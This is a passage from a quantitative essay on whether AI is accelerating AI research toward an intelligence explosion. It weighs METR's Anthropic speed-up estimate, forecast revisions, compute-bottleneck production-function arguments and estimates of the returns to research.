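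The result depends on the choice of analysis. Other reasonable choices give between 1.1x and 2.9x, and including models from all developers gives 1.4x. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later growth, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' are. Unreleased models also affect the result. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that an earlier estimate was about 1.7x before the newest internal models were added. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) points out that much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, so it is uncertain how far the finding extends to messier work.

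METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration. It guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, while other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. It found no obvious bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further over the next year.

Outsiders can't check much of this. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, including the analysis of bottlenecks and the reasons for the 80% figure. Anthropic said it wanted to avoid helping other developers move faster. METR could still freely publish its highest-level conclusions and say which of them depended on redacted evidence. The benchmark trend has some public support, but readers have to take the 80% figure largely on trust.

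Tadepalli (2026) disputes that share in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*. If AI made Anthropic's researchers more productive, the company also had a strong reason to give them more compute for experiments. Allowing for this reduces AI's share to below half. METR's point about training compute doesn't settle the matter, because compute for experiments is a separate input.

The dispute also affects how cautious Aschenbrenner's exponent of 1/6 looks. Cotra estimates that doubling overall progress now takes roughly ten times the labour, and reports that Anthropic staff informally put their speed-up at about 12x. If AI accounts for 80% of the increase to a 1.9-fold pace, it has raised progress by about 1.7x. With 12 times the labour, that implies an exponent of 0.21, which is above 1/6. If AI accounts for only half the increase, the exponent is 0.15, slightly below 1/6.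 Both exponents would be higher if staff overstate their gains, and past surveys suggest that they may. METR (2026) judged an earlier Anthropic staff survey to be weak evidence, partly because of its sample size and framing.

### Forecasts that moved out and back

The AI Futures Project has changed its forecasts twice, largely because it revised its view of how much AI speeds up research. The later forecast it announced in December 2025, which moved the expected arrival of the superhuman coder from 2027 or 2028 to 2032, came more from better modelling than from new evidence.

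By August 2026, the three forecasters in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) had median dates for full coding automation of November 2027, January 2029 and January 2030. Kokotajlo, who had the earliest date, thought AI was making coders about twice as fast.

METR's assessment came out less than three months later. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, took it to mean that AI had sped up overall progress by 1.7x, which would put reality five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. Even under their most aggressive model, the chance of an effect that large by November had been less than 4%. All of them now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. They also used several other methods, but METR's assessment influenced them most, so much of its uncertainty carries over to the new date.

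In this update, a superhuman AI researcher is roughly a system that a company would rather have, with no human researchers, than the best human team in the world with no AI. No current system meets that standard. Anthropic now tracks how much of its AI research and development is done by AI, and Benjamin Todd, quoted by Mowshowitz, extrapolates from its data that Claude would lead the company's research only by mid-2027.

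METR measured people working with AI, while the 25x forecast is about AI working without them. If human judgement is now the slowest part of the cycle, replacing it could speed up research much more. The gain would be much smaller if researchers already spend most of their time waiting for chips.

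## Whether limited compute or harder ideas stop the acceleration

Running more copies of an AI researcher gives a company more ideas and more code, but no more chips to test them on. The copies also use chips that could otherwise run experiments. In *From AGI to Superintelligence*, Aschenbrenner calls limited compute for experiments probably the most important bottleneck, and he accepts that it rules out a million-fold speed-up. The tenfold speed-up he argues for would require automated researchers to make ten times as much progress as people do with each unit of experiment compute.

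### Many researchers, few chips

The version of the objection he finds most compelling comes from his friend James Bradbury. Academic machine learning has at least tens of thousands of researchers, while perhaps a thousand people at the leading labs were doing most of the work on frontier algorithms. If more research effort speeds up progress so much, the academics should be contributing more. Bradbury's explanation is that they don't have the compute.

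Aschenbrenner replies that only a few thousand academics are comparable to lab researchers, and that until recently most of them didn't work on language models. Those who did lacked the labs' unpublished knowledge, so they often compared a new method with a badly tuned version of the old one. This makes academia a poor test of how much compute matters, because academics lack both compute and the labs' knowledge, and nobody can separate the two effects. He adds that Google DeepMind was rumoured to have far more experiment compute than OpenAI, yet didn't seem to be pulling far ahead. That comparison rests on a rumour, and neither reply shows that compute is unimportant.

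He argues mostly that automated researchers could get more out of the chips they have. They could run small experiments and extrapolate. Google's researchers trained the first transformer, the design behind today's language models, on eight chips in a few days. Lab colleagues told him that avoiding bugs and running only informative experiments would cut the compute used on most projects by a factor of 3 to 10. Better judgement might save more. One intern kept proposing experiments to a senior researcher, who could already predict the results. An AI that had learned from millions of experiments might predict results far better, or tell from the first 1% of a training run whether to finish it. Any method that trains a model with a tenth of the compute also lets the company run ten times as many experiments at the same level of capability.

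The savings from avoiding bugs and wasted runs nearly reach the tenfold target by themselves, although the evidence for this is a few informal conversations. The small survey behind *AI 2027* also suggested that researchers could manage with somewhat less compute.

Small experiments are a weaker answer to limited compute than they seem, because some improvements help only at large scale. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* puts the gain from the transformer at 10 to 50 times for large models. Inventing the transformer took little compute, but a small test could have missed much of its value.

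### A ceiling on speed

Economists have a standard formula for two inputs that partly replace each other, the constant-elasticity production function:

Y = [αL^ρ + (1−α)K^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Here Y is the pace of algorithmic progress, L is research labour and K is experiment compute, each relative to its present level, so all three start at 1. The weight α measures how much labour matters at the start, when 1% more labour speeds up progress by α%. The parameter ρ determines how easily one input can replace the other, and the elasticity of substitution is σ = 1/(1−ρ). When ρ is negative, L^ρ shrinks towards zero as labour grows, so with K fixed at 1 the pace can never exceed (1−α)^(1/ρ). For α = 0.5 and ρ = −0.2, that limit is 0.5^(−5), or 32 times the present pace.

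| ρ | Elasticity σ | Pace with 1,000 times the labour | Pace with a million times the labour | Pace with unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 32x | 1,000x | No ceiling |
| −0.1 | 0.91 | 18x | 109x | 1,024x |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 10x | 24x | 32x |
| −0.4 | 0.71 | 4.9x | 5.6x | 5.7x |
| −1 | 0.5 | 2x | 2x | 2x |

With the weight α at 0.5, Aschenbrenner's tenfold acceleration is possible only if ρ is above about −0.3, and the 25x that Kokotajlo and Lifland forecast requires a ρ above about −0.22. Increasing α to 0.7 raises the maximum acceleration at ρ = −0.4 from 5.7x to 20x.

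Epoch AI has argued that the ceiling could be low. Tom Davidson of the think tank Forethought quotes its argument in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). Epoch knows of no good estimate of ρ for AI research, but notes that complementary inputs are common in the rest of the economy. Oberfield and Raval estimate the elasticity between labour and capital in US manufacturing at 0.7, which means a ρ of about −0.4. According to Epoch, a ρ of that size would be enough to end a software-driven acceleration before efficiency had improved tenfold.

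Davidson could not tell where the tenfold figure came from. It doesn't follow from the ceiling alone, because the ceiling limits the speed of progress but not the total amount. If ideas got no harder to find, progress at 5.7 times the normal pace of half an order of magnitude a year would total almost three orders of magnitude in the first year.

### Davidson's reasons for doubt

Davidson gives little weight to estimates from other industries. They mostly come from data in which the ratio of labour to capital varied about twofold, whereas an intelligence explosion would change it by many orders of magnitude. They also measure the effect of more workers, not smarter or faster ones. Over longer periods the estimates are closer to zero. The economist Chad Jones has suggested this is because firms need time to invent methods that suit a new mix of inputs. Very fast AI workers might reorganise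 their research in days or weeks.

Davidson also thinks a limit below a tenfold speed-up is implausible, partly because of what AI researchers have told him they could do with abundant labour. With ρ at −0.4, even trillions of superintelligent researchers could not make algorithms improve more than six times as fast on today's chips. He acknowledges that a sceptic can simply accept such a low limit. The argument will therefore mainly persuade people who already expect large gains from labour.

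A stronger argument is that researchers need experiments, not chips. If algorithms become twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many experiments at a given level of capability, so K doesn't really stay fixed. A sceptic can answer that only experiments close in size to the largest training runs count. Davidson replies that for ten years training runs have grown much faster than the world's stock of AI compute, which has made such experiments scarcer, yet algorithmic progress has not slowed. But that comparison uses the whole world's compute. A leading lab was also increasing its share of the chips, so the number of near-frontier experiments it could run may not have fallen.

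Davidson thinks ρ most likely lies between −0.2 and 0. He concludes that compute probably won't hold back the early stages, when total labour is 10 to 1,000 times the human contribution, but could once it reaches about 100,000 times. The explosion starts at or beyond that point by Aschenbrenner's count. The workforce in *AI 2027* is only a few thousand times the size of a lab's research staff, so it could grow further before compute became a limit.

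In the note for Forethought, Davidson estimated a 10% to 40% chance of a software intelligence explosion, which he defined as at least five orders of magnitude of progress in under a year without new hardware. So although he was a leading defender of the idea, he thought Aschenbrenner's central forecast was probably wrong.

### Evidence from four labs

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure the elasticity for AI research itself. Their model describes how fast the quality of algorithms, A, improves:

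dA/dt = θ A^φ F(K, L)^λ

F combines compute and labour by the formula above, and θ is a constant. The exponent λ, which is at most 1, is the parallelisation penalty. As algorithms improve, proportional gains get harder to find if the exponent φ is below 1 and easier if it is above 1. Once AI can replace researchers, L grows along with A, because better algorithms let the same chips run more copies. The condition for explosive growth then depends on the elasticity.

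| Elasticity of substitution | Condition for explosive growth |
|---|---|
| Above 1 (substitutes) | φ + λ > 1 |
| Exactly 1 | φ + αλ > 1 |
| Below 1 (complements) | φ > 1 |

If compute and labour are complements, F reaches its ceiling, and growth can keep accelerating only if ideas get easier to find. Whitfill and Wu consider it fairly implausible that ideas get easier to find, because then even a fixed staff of humans would produce an explosion.

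Whitfill and Wu inferred the elasticity of substitution between compute and staff from 27 observations of how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek combined the two between 2014 and 2024. As compute became much cheaper relative to wages, the labs used far more of it per employee. This gave an elasticity of 2.58, which makes the two inputs substitutes. In a second version, they replaced raw compute with the number of near-frontier experiments a lab could run, meaning its research compute divided by its training compute, and the elasticity fell to −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

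Both results reflect the same shift in spending from wages to compute. Labs spent a growing share of their money on compute as its unit price fell, which suggests they could substitute compute for labor. But training runs kept growing, so the price of a near-frontier experiment rose faster than wages. If labs spent a growing share on experiments even as they got more expensive, they probably couldn't do without them.

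The data are too weak to choose between the two estimates. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they set it at a third of training compute for every lab in every year, based on a news report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption makes the number of near-frontier experiments constant, so they warn that the second estimate could be badly wrong. Adding training compute to the regression changed the first estimate completely, which should not have happened if that version were right.

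Some forecasts assume an answer. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) models algorithmic progress as a result of investment in compute, which rules out a software-only explosion.

### When ideas get harder to find

Even with enough chips, the automated workforce might only keep progress going at its present rate, because researchers tend to make the easy discoveries first, so each tenfold gain takes more effort than the last. Aschenbrenner estimates that sustaining the trend for four more years might take thousands of researchers at a lab, and he expects 100 million automated ones. It would be a strange coincidence if automation supplied exactly the effort needed to maintain the current rate. This argument holds even if the automated workforce is much smaller than he expects.

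It is harder to show that the acceleration would last. Better algorithms let the same chips run more copies, so a tenfold gain in efficiency brings ten times the research effort. If the next tenfold gain needs less than ten times the effort, the process sustains itself and speeds up. If it needs more, the process slows down. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, describes a common way to estimate this:

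r = growth rate of algorithmic efficiency / growth rate of research inputs

Progress is self-sustaining if r is above 1, and Aschenbrenner's rough numbers give an r of 2. Gains of half an order of magnitude a year compound to a 100-fold gain in four years, during which research effort at a leading lab grew perhaps tenfold. The next 100-fold gain would require only ten times as much research effort and would provide 100 times as much automated effort.

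Daniel Eth and Davidson made a fuller case in a 2025 report. Davidson later wrote that the returns look comfortably good enough for an explosion if ρ is 0, although he now thinks 0 is slightly too high. Whitfill and Wu describe the wider evidence on the returns to research as imperfect and mixed.

Aschenbrenner's calculation leaves out compute. Labs added chips as well as people in those four years, but in a software intelligence explosion the number of chips would stop growing. Suppose experiment compute grew fourfold a year, the rate *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) gives for the largest training runs. Suppose also that compute and labour count equally, with ρ at 0. Total research input then grew about 50-fold in four years, and better algorithms would increase only the labour half of it. With both corrections, his r falls from 2 to about 0.6.

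The result also depends on how fast algorithms have been improving, and newer estimates are higher than his. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* finds that the training compute needed to reach a given capability falls about sixfold each year, compared with about threefold in earlier work. Davidson has heard rumours of tenfold yearly gains. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates that the compute needed to match an existing capability falls 16- to 60-fold each year. This catch-up rate probably overstates progress at the frontier, because latecomers can learn from the leaders.

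| Yearly gain in efficiency | r, counting only people | r, if compute is half the input and stops growing |
|---|---|---|
| 3x | 1.9 | 0.6 |
| 6x | 3.1 | 0.9 |
| 10x | 4.0 | 1.2 |
| 16x | 4.8 | 1.4 |

On these assumptions, progress sustains itself only if efficiency improves more than about sevenfold a year, a threshold within the range of current estimates. This makes the case for self-sustaining progress weaker than in Davidson's summary, mainly because of the assumed growth in compute.

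Davidson examines a further reason to lower r. If an algorithm works better at larger scale, part of its measured benefit comes from the bigger training runs that followed its discovery, which a fixed stock of chips would not allow. In his example, which uses invented numbers, a company trains its 2026 model with three times the compute of its 2025 model. The old algorithms would have needed 3.3 times the 2026 model's compute to match it. At the 2025 scale, the new algorithms reduce the compute needed by only a factor of 2.5. He thinks the bias is small because companies probably measure progress every few months. But correcting for it in his example removes about a quarter of the gain on a logarithmic scale, enough to lower an r of 1.2 to 0.9.

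### Algorithms and compute in recent models

Evidence from Anthropic suggests that most progress has come from better algorithms. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), by Anthropic's chief science officer Jared Kaplan, published the company's history of pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text before later stages of training. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), most Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, including some that set new records, and Kaplan credits rapid algorithmic progress.

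According to a Chinese report, 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), Kaplan wrote that algorithmic progress has been the main source of growth in capabilities over the past few years, and that a developer might stay at the frontier without using more than 10^26 operations in one run. He still called compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning use so much of it.

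His figures also support Aschenbrenner's view that large gains don't always need a bigger pretraining run. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 130 on Anthropic's capability index and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 140, although their pretraining loss was almost the same.

If algorithms produced most of the recent gains, freezing the size of training runs would directly remove only the smaller part of progress. When training runs are modest, near-frontier experiments also need less compute. But Anthropic found its algorithms while its spending on compute was growing, so nobody can tell from its record how many it would have found with a fixed stock of chips. The same limitation applies to the acceleration METR measured at Anthropic.

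### A surge that runs out

Aschenbrenner's argument doesn't require r to be above 1. If a country raised its spending on science from 1% to 20% of GDP, its growth rate would not stay higher forever, but it could be much higher for decades. Similarly, a million-fold increase in research effort could bring several orders of magnitude of progress before the effect faded. He accepts that there is some physical limit. A gain of 25 orders of magnitude is absurd, because it would mean training GPT-4 with fewer than about ten operations, but the existing trend alone would bring five in another decade.

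The size of such a surge depends on both objections. With a million times the labour, ρ at −0.2 and a fixed number of experiments, the first table shows that research would go 24 times as fast if ideas got no harder to find. Effort that has grown tenfold in four years adds up to about 1.7 years of work at the current rate, so one year at 24 times that rate multiplies the total by about 15. With his r of 2, the gain in efficiency is the square of that, a little over 200-fold. That is slightly more than two orders of magnitude, or nearly five years of progress in one year, well short of Aschenbrenner's ten years.

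If every gain in efficiency also multiplies the number of useful experiments, as Davidson argues, the same calculation passes five orders of magnitude in about four weeks with the other numbers unchanged. The only difference is the assumption about whether researchers learn as much from experiments that use less compute. Four weeks is not a realistic forecast, because a single large training run can take months. Mathematically, this kind of growth becomes infinite in a finite time, but Genewein and colleagues point out that frictions in real systems typically turn it into an S-shaped curve long before that point.
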